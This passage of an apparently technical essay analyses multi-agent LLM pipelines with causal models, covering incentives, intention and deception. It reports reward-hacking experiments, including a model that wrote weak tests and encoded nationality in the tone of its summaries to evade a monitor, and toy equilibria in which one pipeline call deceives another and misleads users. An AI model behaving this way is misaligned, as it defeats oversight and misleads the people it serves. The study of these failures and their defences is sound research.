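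"Approximately one agent" here means that the forecast has a small average error over a particular set of interventions. The simulation's set did not include, for example, changing how much citizens suffer from world pollution or switching voting systems halfway through. The merged model's accuracy on the product pipeline also depends on the set of interventions. It correctly predicts the advice about faulty products 80% of the time when the reader's bonus is drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5, but only half the time when the range is 0 to 0.2.

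### How much freedom the modeler has

Jørgensen and colleagues put almost no limits on the translation of interventions, because they think any further restrictions should depend on the application. In the voting simulation, that leaves a lot of room. Take any pollution levels at all, whatever produced them, and set

$$\frac{A_c}{B_c} = 2\left(q_c + \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q\right)$$

for every country. Substituting this into the equilibrium formula gives back exactly those levels. The network saw the changes to all 1,000 citizens and could set all five ratios, so a sufficiently powerful network could have fitted any voting system without randomness, including one that served nobody's interests. The low error for median voting shows that the translation was easy to learn, which is weaker evidence of agency than it first appears. A stricter test would let each country's ratio depend only on changes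 to its own citizens. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting would still pass that test exactly.

Interpretability researchers have run into the same problem. They use causal abstraction to check whether a neural network implements a particular algorithm, by swapping parts of its internal state between inputs and seeing whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the translation between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions, including that the network keeps all the information in its input and solves the task.

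Their experiments suggest that even the last assumption is often unnecessary. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name Juana. A flexible translation matched an algorithm for this task to language models with 100% accuracy, even though the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only after the model had been fully trained.

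Restricting the translation reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an added neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. No other part of the model uses this neuron. A linear translation can still combine it with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined feature between sentences then changes the verb, as if the model used gender to choose between "is" and "are". They found similar spurious features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

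These results do not apply directly to pipelines, because a modeler usually works with a few named messages and chooses the translation by hand. But the same mistake is still possible. If a coarse node combines a log entry that no call reads with a note that the writer reads, changing both together would make the log entry look important. Testing each part separately would expose the error.

The modeler also has to decide which real actions count as which interventions. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate the problem with a dialogue in which Sofia predicts what will happen if Omar sets one of two variables to 5. His first attempt doesn't set it to 5, so she asks him to try again. His second does, but the result differs from her prediction, and she replies that he changed the other variable as well. She accepts only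 the third attempt, which gives exactly the result she predicted. Jørgensen et al. prove that if an action counts as an intervention whenever its results fit the model's own definition of that intervention, no experiment can refute a model that fits the observational data. Their practical example is trying to make a language model more honest. Developers might train it on human ratings or on feedback guided by written principles, and researchers have not agreed on whether these are the same intervention.

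The operator of the product pipeline could face the same dispute. Suppose it raises the reader's bonus by retraining the reader, and the reader's new notes are so long that the writer misreads them. A defender of the merged model could say that the retraining also changed the style of the notes, so it wasn't the intended intervention. That reply may be fair once, but the test loses its meaning if the defender can give it after every failure, so the operator should write down before the experiment which kinds of retraining count as a change in the bonus alone.

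Even a model that passes can be useless. The same paper notes that a model with a single variable that always equals 0 is valid under any reasonable interpretation. A coarse model that recorded only whether the product pipeline returned some text would be just as hard to refute. A merged model is useful only if it keeps the variables the modeler cares about, such as whether users receive warnings.

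### Composition by pooling

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a very different criterion. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which describes both what it expects and what it wants. An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. To combine several agents, they multiply their probabilities, each raised to the power of the agent's weight, and rescale the result:

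$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i} P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

Here *β*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of agent *i*, the weights sum to 1, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. The agents form a composite agent if each agent's expected welfare is at least as high under the pooled distribution as under its own distribution.

Suppose two calls each choose among three products to recommend, and have equal weight.

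| Product | First call | Second call | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9375 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.03125 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03125 |

Pooling moves probability toward the product that both calls favor. Each call's expected welfare rises from about −0.358 to about −0.318, so they compose.

With only two outcomes, "buy" and "don't buy", two agents that disagree can never both benefit from pooling. An agent that gives "buy" a probability above one half gains only if the pool's probability is even higher, and an agent below one half gains only if the pool's is even lower. The pool always lies between the two agents, so it lowers the higher probability and raises the lower one. Both could gain only if the higher probability were below one half and the lower one above it, which is impossible. Two calls that say "buy" at different rates therefore can't form a composite agent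 by this standard, even if they work together perfectly.

Averaging the probabilities instead of multiplying them never makes one member better off without making another worse off, however many outcomes there are. Lee and colleagues point out that averaging amounts to picking one agent at random and letting it decide. This random dictator rule also did badly in the voting simulation, although the problem there was predicting the outcome rather than the members' welfare.

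The pooling criterion does little to identify a system's actual parts. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be split into as many distinct subagents as one likes. They therefore present their results as a mathematical baseline and do not require the subagents to correspond to identifiable parts of a trained model. A group can also benefit from joining a larger group while one of its own subagents becomes worse off.

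In pipelines, pooling fits best where several calls score the same options and a program multiplies their probabilities. It fits the reader and the writer poorly, because one produces a note, the other produces advice, and neither scores the other's output. The two criteria can also give different answers for the same system. The two frozen calls in the table form a composite agent under Lee and colleagues' criterion, because both score higher under the pool. They do not form a non-trivial agent under Jørgensen and colleagues' criterion, because they would recommend product A just as often if every customer started returning it.

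## When does merging change the incentive analysis?

Safety researchers often draw an influence diagram to find out what a system has an incentive to influence, such as its users' opinions. A one-agent diagram and a many-agent diagram can both predict a pipeline's outputs correctly, yet an important incentive may be visible in only one of them.

### Incentives with one decision

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) covers incentives for a single player who makes a single decision. It defines each incentive in terms of expected utility and gives a test for it that needs only the graph.

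| Incentive | Meaning | Graph test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information on X | Observing X before deciding would raise the player's best expected utility | Add an information link from X to the decision. Look for an active path from X to a utility downstream of the decision, taking the decision and its other observations as observed |
| Response incentive on X | Under every optimal policy, some change to X would change the decision | Remove the links from observations that fail the test above. Look for a directed path from X to the decision |
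| Instrumental control incentive on X | The decision affects utility by way of X | Look for a directed path from the decision through X to a utility |

In one of their examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their high school and gender. Race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects grades, but gender has no effect on them. The school helps the model predict grades, so the model has a response incentive on race, even though race is not an input. It has no response incentive on gender, which is an input. Race has no value of information, because it would add nothing to the prediction once the school is known. If the university removed school from the inputs, the response incentive on race would disappear.

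The definition of an instrumental control incentive has to separate control that serves a purpose from mere side effects. Suppose the player's decision stayed as it was, but X took the value it would have had under another decision *d*. Write the resulting utility as *U* with the subscript *X*<sub>d</sub>. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy π*, there are observations pa and a decision *d* for which

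$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}]$$

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The lecturer has an incentive to control attendance, because it depends on the decision and affects the results. Illness among students also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no incentive to control it because the decision can't change it. An older concept, the value of control, depends only on whether the player would benefit from being able to set a variable. By that standard, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, although it can't do so.

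As with the test for strategic relevance, a missing path rules the incentive out, but a path shows only that some model with that graph has the incentive. The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is.

### Several decisions or several players

These definitions refer to "every optimal policy", which makes sense when there is only one player. In a game, a policy is optimal only relative to the other players' policies, and there may be several equilibria. Mishra and colleagues therefore ask questions about a causal game relative to a set of policy profiles. Hammond and colleagues suggest doing the same for incentives, by asking whether a player has the incentive in any rational outcome of the game.

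The answer can depend on which equilibrium the reader and writer are in. Suppose the operator of the product pipeline gives the reader and the writer a reward of 1 each whenever the advice is correct. In one equilibrium, the reader warns about faulty products and the writer follows the notes, so the writer would gain nothing from seeing the test report. In another, the reader always writes "clear" and the writer always advises buying. The writer's advice is then correct for 80% of products, and seeing the report would raise its expected reward by 0.2.

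Another difficulty is that information can hurt a player if others know the player has it. In the earlier investment bot example, the bot lost Alice's trust once it could tell that its free trial had ended. If the bot acquired this information without Alice's knowledge, she would still trust it, and it could steal her money.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that Milch and Koller applied the test for useful observations to multi-agent diagrams in 2008, but that removing the information links that fail this test can eliminate some Nash equilibria. For example, suppose one call chooses a page layout and a second call, the reviewer, sees the layout and decides whether to approve the page. The first call scores 1 for approval, and the reviewer scores the same whatever it does. In one equilibrium, the reviewer approves only layout 1, so the first call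 chooses layout 1. Seeing the layout doesn't improve the reviewer's score, but this equilibrium couldn't exist without the link from the layout to the reviewer's decision.

There has been more progress on diagrams with one player who makes several decisions. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) proves that a graphical test for the value of information is complete for diagrams where the player can work out its decision rules one at a time, in some order. But relabelling the reader and the writer as one player doesn't produce such a diagram, because each one's decision rule depends on the other's.

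### The actor and the critic

The actor-critic system is the best-studied case in which the choice of diagram changes the incentives. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action the actor takes, and the critic's utility depends on how accurate that prediction is. The action affects a state, which determines the actual reward.

For a numerical example, suppose there are two actions and two states. State 1 brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and state 0 does so with probability 0.2. Action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.8, and action 0 does so with probability 0.3. An accurate critic predicts

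$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76 \text{ for action 1}, \qquad 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41 \text{ for action 0}$$

The actor therefore chooses action 1. If an engineer swapped the effects of the two actions, the critic would swap its predictions and the actor would choose action 0. Intuitively, the system as a whole is trying to reach state 1 and obtain the reward.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a diagram of this system that seems reasonable but hides the system's aim. The researcher Paul Christiano had raised this problem in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis. In the diagram, the critic is the only agent and the action is a chance node. The only directed path from the critic's decision to its utility runs through the prediction. Neither the state nor the reward is on this path, so the test finds no incentive to influence either.

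The mistake is to treat the actor as fixed. The experiments described earlier for finding decisions would reveal this, because the actor's choices change when the critic's predictions change, and would lead to a diagram with two players. But applying the test to each player separately still fails to find an incentive to change the state. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and no path to that prediction runs through the state. The critic's predictions adapt to how actions affect the state, but the critic cannot change the state.

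Kenton and colleagues also drew a third diagram that leaves out the critic. A single agent chooses the action, the action affects the state, and the state affects the reward, which is the agent's utility. The state and the reward are now on the path, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on both. They regarded this diagram as accurate but less detailed, though they didn't prove it.

Jørgensen and colleagues supplied the proof in 2026 as their Proposition 17. It shows that the one-agent diagram is a strong mechanised abstraction of the two-player one, so the two agree under every translatable change. The action, the state and the reward keep the same values and mechanisms in both models, and the modeler drops the critic and the two original utilities. Let *r*<sub>0</sub> and *r*<sub>1</sub> be the probabilities of a reward in the two states, and *s*<sub>a</sub> the probability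 that action *a* leads to state 1. For any values of these numbers, the critic in the detailed model predicts

$$q_a = s_a r_1 + (1 - s_a) r_0$$

and the actor picks the action with the higher prediction. In the one-agent model, *q*<sub>a</sub> is the expected reward from action *a*, and the agent picks the action for which it is higher. Both models break ties in favor of action 1, so they always choose the same action. A similar calculation covers changes to the action's own mechanism. Since every setting of the coarse mechanisms also has a counterpart in the detailed model, the abstraction is strong. The proof also shows that the merged agent plays a best response with the reward as its utility.

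The result depends on Jørgensen and colleagues' assumption that the critic predicts the reward correctly for both actions. The critic's utility, however, depends only on its prediction for the action that the actor takes. If the critic predicts 0.41 for action 0 and, wrongly, 0.1 for action 1, the actor chooses action 0, and the mistake about action 1 doesn't lower the critic's utility. Neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone, but the system's average reward is 0.41, not the 0.76 that the merged model predicts. Designers of such systems usually make the actor try different actions during training, which gives the critic an incentive to correct such mistakes.

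### Splitting one agent into short-sighted steps

Merging reveals an incentive in the actor-critic system. Conversely, developers can remove incentives by training a model as if it were a series of separate agents. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a defense against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The defense is aimed at multi-step plans in which an early step sets up a later one and a human overseer may not notice.

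Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to raise the sum of present and future rewards. The name MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Under this method, training adjusts each action only to raise the reward for that step. To keep the model from being short-sighted in practice, an overseer adds an approval score based on how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. With *r*<sub>i</sub> for the reward at step *i* and γ for the weight on the future, the two objectives are

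$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\Big] \;\text{ (ordinary)} \qquad\qquad r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i \;\text{ (MONA)}$$

where *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> the overseer's approval.

Theorem 3.1 in the paper applies the graph test for instrumental control to ordinary training and MONA. Under ordinary training, an action leads to a state, which leads to all the later states and their rewards. Since all these rewards count as utilities, the model has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, the utilities for an action are the immediate reward and the approval for that step. The action still affects later states, but no path leads from them to those two utilities, so the model has no incentive to control them. The model still has an incentive to control the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, for example by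 misleading the overseer about a plan.

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests that made the coding step easy. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

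The second setting resembles the reader and the writer. A model summarized a loan application, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and it rarely triggered the monitor. Its summaries described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the decision step used this difference. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality. Changing the nationality on each application sharply lowered the ordinary model's score but did not affect the MONA model's.

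The third setting is a simple grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task once it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and collect two rewards. An agent trained with a longer horizon learned to do this, while the fully short-sighted agent did not.

Another test on the loan task determined the approval for a summary by passing it to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and scoring the resulting decision. The model again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. According to the graph test, the incentive returned because a path now runs from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval. Freezing a later component doesn't remove an earlier one's incentive to influence it, as long as the earlier one's reward depends on the outcome.

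Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction with two separate agents, expecting ordinary training to produce collusion that MONA would prevent. The agents explored ways to collude, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 or 0.01 to reveal whether they would pay much. But they ended up competing under both methods, so the test was inconclusive.

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that take only one step, such as code that stores the expected answers. It also removes only the incentive that comes from training, so a model could still pursue a long plan for another reason or stumble on one. It can also reduce performance, because the model won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA mainly for systems much more capable than those of early 2025. They did not recommend it for the systems of that time, because the risks were still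 limited.

### Incentives in the product pipeline

In the product pipeline, the choice of owner and the choice of payoff both affect the incentives and are easily confused. In one version, the reader earns 1, minus 0.1 for each warning, and the writer earns 1 for correct advice. If they are separate players, the reader never warns, and the writer always advises buying and earns 0.8. The writer would earn 1 if the operator put the test report in the writer's prompt, so the report is worth 0.2 to the writer. The writer has no incentive to control the purchase, because its score depends only on the product's soundness and the advice.

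Now suppose a modeler treats the two calls as one agent that earns 1 for every purchase. If users follow the advice, this agent always advises buying and earns 1, the maximum, so the report is worth nothing to it. The agent does have an instrumental control incentive on the purchase, which lies on the path from the advice to the earnings. If the purchase took the value it would have had after the advice "don't buy", the agent's earnings would fall from 1 to 0.

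An engineer could test these two models by adding the report to the writer's prompt. If the writer is a separate player that pursues accuracy, it will start advising against the one product in five that is faulty, and purchases will drop from 1 to 0.8 per product. If the pipeline acts as one agent that pursues purchases, the advice will stay the same.

However, the two models differ in both the owner and the payoff. To isolate the effect of merging, the modeler can relabel the two calls as one player that receives the sum of their original scores. The table compares all three models. In the rows about the note, the rule for the advice is fixed at its best setting, so the note is the only decision.

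| | Separate players | One player, sum of the scores | One player, paid per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from showing the report to the writer | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Incentive for the note to depend on the report | No | Yes | No |
| Incentive to control the advice through the note | No | Yes | No |
| Incentive to control the purchase | No | No | Yes |

The incentive to control the purchase comes entirely from the change of payoff. With the original scores, merging instead creates an incentive to use the note to improve the advice, because the merged player's score depends on the advice and a separate reader's doesn't. Merging also removes most of the report's value to the writer, because the merged player already passes on the information in its notes. The remaining 0.02 is what the merged player would save by no longer having to write warnings.

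Some incentives exist only in the split model. Suppose the operator moves 0.5 from the writer's score to the reader's score each time the writer advises buying. There is still an equilibrium in which the reader always writes "clear" and the writer follows the notes. In that equilibrium, the reader has an incentive to control the transfer, because a warning would reduce its score by 0.5 in addition to the usual 0.1. A merged player receives the sum of the two scores, so the transfer cancels out and the player has no incentive to control it. The graph alone would not show this, because the merged model still has the path from the note through the transfer to the two scores.

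### A hidden dependence on users

In the examples so far, the arrows between ordinary variables were correct, and the hard part was choosing the players. An incentive analysis can also fail because one component has learned from the behavior of something outside the path.

Everitt and colleagues discuss an algorithm that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the algorithm has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. It might promote posts that provoke strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the algorithm for predicted clicks instead, using a model of the user's original opinions. The changed opinions are then no longer on any path to the reward, so by the test the algorithm has no incentive to influence them. *Path-Specific Objectives for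 Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops this approach for "delicate" parts of the world that an agent should have no incentive to control.

Kenton and colleagues show that the new diagram leaves out how the developers built the click predictor. Developers commonly train it on data from past users, whose clicks reflect how earlier recommendations had changed their opinions. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the training data would change, and so would the predictions and then the algorithm's policy. A diagram with mechanism nodes shows this as a path from how users' opinions change, to how the reward works, to the algorithm's decision rule. The algorithm adapts to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a sign that the influence is goal-directed.

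The product pipeline could have the same problem. Suppose the operator rewards the writer according to a model that predicts purchases from advice, and retrains this model monthly on sales data. The actual purchase isn't on any path to the writer's reward, because the reward depends only on the advice and the prediction. At first, the model predicts a purchase after "buy" and none after "don't buy", so the writer always advises buying. If a fault in the web page then reverses the advice users see, next month's model will predict the opposite, and the writer will learn to advise against every product. The purchase predictor plays the same role as the critic in the actor-critic system.

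Everitt and colleagues warn that the predictions must reflect what the original user would click. They suggest training a predictor on how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own. Kenton and colleagues state more generally that the graph tests are reliable only if no arrows lead into the mechanisms of chance and utility nodes. An engineer can't check this from a diagram of a single request, because the check requires knowing how the developers produced each component, including the data they used.

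### Incentives that players have only together

Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis needs a multi-agent concept, which in the actor-critic system should capture how the actor and critic jointly influence the state and the reward. Neither player has the incentive alone, because the critic adapts to how actions affect the state but can't change the state, while the actor can change the state but adapts only to the critic.

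This suggests one possible test. A group passes if some member's decision affects the variable and also adapts, perhaps through other members, to how the variable affects what follows. The actor and the critic pass as a group. A weather forecaster and an umbrella seller who relies on the forecasts do not, because neither affects the weather. The test would also detect the hidden dependence in the recommender example if the modeler counted the click predictor as a member of the group.

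A full definition would also have to specify whether an incentive must exist in every equilibrium or in just one, since the reader's incentive to control the transfer disappears if the writer ignores the notes. It would have to specify which players know about a change and can respond to it, and how to treat payoffs that cancel out within the group.

There still seems to be no general definition that does all this. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues described extending incentive analysis to several agents and decisions as an important next step. The 2026 proof for the actor-critic system needs no new concept because the system has a faithful model with one agent and one decision, to which the existing test applies. That approach doesn't work for a pipeline like the layout game, where calls that play best responses can settle on either layout and the one-agent model is unfaithful. An engineer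 would have to examine the incentives in each equilibrium separately.

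## Who deceives when one component knows and another speaks?

Deception requires more than an incentive to influence someone's decision. A shop assistant who earns a commission on every sale may still tell customers the truth. Deception also depends on what each side believes, and in a pipeline, the call that receives the evidence may not be the one that advises the user. In the product pipeline, the reader receives the test report and the writer gives the advice. If users buy faulty products because of that advice, the deceiver could be the reader, the writer, the two calls treated as one agent, or nobody.

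### Deception in a causal game

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use definitions that refer only to an agent's behavior, including what it would have done in other circumstances:

- An agent *believes* a proposition φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.
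- An agent *intentionally causes* an outcome if the outcome gives it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative. If the outcome were certain to happen anyway, the agent would not mind switching to the alternative.
- An agent S *deceives* an agent T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes φ although φ is false, and S does not believe φ.

Their main example is a war game. A signaler is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its own strength and either defends its position or retreats. An opponent sees this move but not the signaler's strength, and decides whether to attack. The opponent scores 1 for attacking a weak signaler or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaler gets 2 if the opponent does not attack. It gets another 1 for the move that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak.

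In one Nash equilibrium, the signaler always defends and the opponent attacks only after a retreat. Leaving a defender alone is right 90% of the time, so the opponent has no reason to change. The table compares this policy with an honest one, in which the signaler defends if strong and retreats if weak.

| Signaler's policy | Payoff if strong | Payoff if weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
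| Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, if the opponent never attacked | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When a weak signaler defends, it meets all three conditions for deception. The opponent falsely believes that the signaler is strong, because it holds back as it would if it had observed a strong signaler, and it would have attacked if it had observed a weak one. The signaler intentionally causes the opponent to hold back, because it would prefer the honest policy if the opponent were never going to attack. The signaler does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend whether it had observed that it was strong or weak.

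Sahbane and colleagues turn the definition into an algorithm that checks every possible setting of the game and reports deception if the conditions hold in any of them. They use this check as a shield during training. The learner starts from a policy known to be safe and moves to a better one only if the check finds no deception. They compare the shield with a method that cuts the path from the signaler's move to the other player's decision during training. Both methods produced the best honest policy in the war game.

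In a second game, one player sees a number from 0 to 2 and reports it to another player, who bets on it. One time in ten, the first player gains more if the bet is wrong in a particular way. The first player can earn only by influencing the bet, so cutting that path left it with nothing to learn. With the shield, it still found the best honest policy. An exhaustive check works for games this small, and Sahbane and colleagues suggest random sampling for larger ones.

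### What an agent intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of intention. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the insurance money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He knows the car will burn but does not intend to destroy it, because he would still want the fire even if the car were certain to burn without it.

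Some cases need a more careful definition of intention. Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes, and no single reason would have been enough. So the definition lets an agent intend a set of outcomes, as long as no smaller set would have been enough. This excludes side effects, such as the newsletter Alice receives as a donor. A spy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy did not cause this intentionally. So the definition also specifies the settings in which the agent intends the outcome.

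Formally, suppose an agent follows policy π and could have followed π̂. It intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables *Y* in a set of settings *W* if these are the smallest sets for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi}\mid W}\Big]$$

The left side is the agent's expected utility under its actual policy. The right side is its expected utility under the alternative, except that in the settings *W* the variables *Y* take the values they would have had under π. In the war game, *Y* is the opponent's decision and *W* contains the cases where the signaler is weak. The left side is 2.9 and the right side is 3.

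Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause only outcomes that its decision actually causes in its own model of the world. In a well-known example they discuss, Louis sets out to kill his uncle and, on the way, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, a reader whose model of the world contains no users cannot intend a purchase. In the graph, intention requires the same path as an instrumental control incentive.

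Since it is hard to examine an AI system's model of the world, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral test of intention. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. In their test of GPT-4, a user who feared they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to get emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This change is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention.

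The test can mislead because telling a model about an outcome may change more than its beliefs about that outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

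The formal definition covers only agents that make one decision, and Ward and colleagues leave longer sequences to future work. Each call in the split product pipeline makes one decision, so the definition applies if the modeler holds the other players' rules fixed. A relabelled merged player makes two decisions, the note and the advice. The simplest way to apply the definition there is to combine them into a single answer, as we do in the cases that follow.

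### Both calls earn from purchases

The product pipeline can mislead users under several reward schemes. In each of the four cases below, the advice is to buy every product, and the user follows it. A user who buys a faulty product acts as they would if they had seen that it was sound, and would not have bought it if they had seen the fault, so in every case the user falsely believes the product is sound. The cases differ in who intends the purchase and who else believes the product is sound.

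The honest alternative is a reader that warns about every faulty product and no others, paired with a writer that follows the notes. We look at how a writer's rule treats a warning to decide what the writer would have done if it had observed a fault.

In scheme (a), the reader and the writer each earn 1 for every purchase. At least two equilibria lead to the same advice:

| Reader's rule | Writer's rule | Who deceives the user |
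|---|---|---|
| Warn about faulty products | Always advise buying | The writer |
| Always write "clear" | Follow the note | The reader |

Both calls earn 1 per product in each equilibrium. They cannot earn more than that, so neither gains by changing its rule.

In the first equilibrium, the writer receives honest warnings and ignores them. Ignoring them earns it 1, while following them would earn 0.8. If users were certain to buy the faulty products anyway, following the warnings would also earn 1, so the writer intends those purchases. It does not believe that the faulty products are sound, because a warning makes no difference to its advice. The reader cannot intentionally cause the purchases, because its notes do not affect them.

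In the second equilibrium, the reader is the one that would lose 0.2 by being honest. It intends the user to buy faulty products, and it writes "clear" whatever the report shows. The writer trusts the notes and would have advised against a product if they had contained a warning, so it falsely believes that every product is sound. The reader deceives both the writer and the user.

A merged player that earns from purchases always advises buying. It intends the user to buy faulty products and does not believe they are sound, so it deceives the user in both equilibria. That verdict is correct, but the operator cannot use it to identify which call to fix. The operator could find out by putting a warning about a faulty product in the writer's prompt. The writer would still advise buying in the first equilibrium but would advise against it in the second.

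The second equilibrium is not sequentially rational, which would require every player to respond optimally even to observations that never occur in equilibrium. If a warning did arrive, the writer would lose a sale by passing it on, so its rule is a best response only because the reader never warns. Kenton and colleagues mention a different refinement, subgame-perfect equilibrium, but it does not exclude this equilibrium. The writer cannot see which kind of product a warning is about, so no separate subgame starts at its decision.

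The second equilibrium could still arise in practice. If the writer starts out following the notes and the reader never warns, the writer has no experience from which to learn otherwise.

An experiment may also fail to detect the first writer's intention. If the operator guaranteed the purchases, honest advice would earn the writer only as much as its current advice, so the writer might not change its behavior. Ward and colleagues show that the behavioral and formal definitions of intention agree for an agent that is optimal under every intervention and keeps a policy over an alternative only if that policy earns strictly more. The operator could break the tie by adding a small bonus for accurate advice during the test.

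### Misled users without a deceiver

In scheme (b), the reader loses 0.1 for each warning and the writer earns 1 for correct advice. The reader then never warns and the writer advises buying everything, although honest notes would raise their combined score from 1.8 to 1.98.

The reader saw the faults and left them out, but not to influence anyone. Even if the purchases were certain, honest notes would still lower its average utility by 0.02, so it would still write "clear". The same is true if we guarantee the writer's advice instead. Both the advice and the purchases are side effects of short notes, like the damage to Alice's car.

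The writer doesn't intend the purchases either, since it has no incentive to control them. If it follows the notes, it also believes what it tells the user. No player deceives the users, even though they buy faulty products one time in five.

Merging the calls into one player is misleading in either of two ways. If the merged player receives the sum of the two scores, its best policy is to warn users, so the model fails to predict the bad advice. A modeler who noticed this might instead give the merged player a utility of 1 per purchase. This would fit the advice perfectly, but it would imply that the pipeline deceives users to make sales, when neither call is rewarded for a sale.

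### Deception inside the pipeline

In scheme (c), the reader earns 1 per purchase and the writer earns 1 for correct advice. In one equilibrium, the reader always writes "clear" and the writer follows the notes. The reader earns 1, and the writer's advice is correct 80% of the time, which is the best the writer can do without information about the faults. Unlike the similar equilibrium in scheme (a), this one is sequentially rational if the writer would take a warning as a sign of a fault, because the writer would then score higher by advising against the product.

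The reader now deceives the writer. Honest notes would earn the reader 0.8, or 1 if the writer were certain to advise buying anyway, so the reader intends that advice. The writer falsely believes the faulty products are sound, and the reader does not. The reader also deceives the user through the writer. The writer deceives nobody, since it believes its own advice and gains nothing from a purchase.

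The game also has an equilibrium in which the writer ignores the notes and always advises buying. The reader's notes then have no effect, so nobody deceives anyone, although users receive the same advice.

Whether a merged player deceives the user depends on how the modeler combines the purchase and accuracy scores. When a product is faulty, the merged player scores 1 for the purchase if it advises the user to buy, and 1 for accuracy if it advises against buying. With equal weights, always advising the user to buy and giving honest advice both score 1.8 on average. Because honest advice scores just as well, the merged player does not intend the purchases even if it always advises buying. If purchases count slightly more than accuracy, it strictly prefers to advise buying and deceives the user, whereas if they count slightly less, it gives honest advice.

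The deception of the writer disappears whatever the weights, because the writer is no longer a separate player with its own beliefs. This could lead the operator to the wrong repair. If the operator concluded that the pipeline deceives users and retrained the writer to be more accurate, nothing would change, because the writer is already as accurate as the notes allow. Putting the test report in the writer's prompt would solve the problem. The same change would not help in scheme (a), because there the writer gains from every purchase.

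The split model also shows where to apply the methods that Sahbane and colleagues tested. A shield on the reader would reject the rule of always writing "clear" and settle on honest notes, which earn the reader 0.8. As in their second game, cutting the path from the note to the advice during training would leave the reader with nothing to learn, because the reader earns money only by influencing the writer.

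### A tuning process that prefers silence

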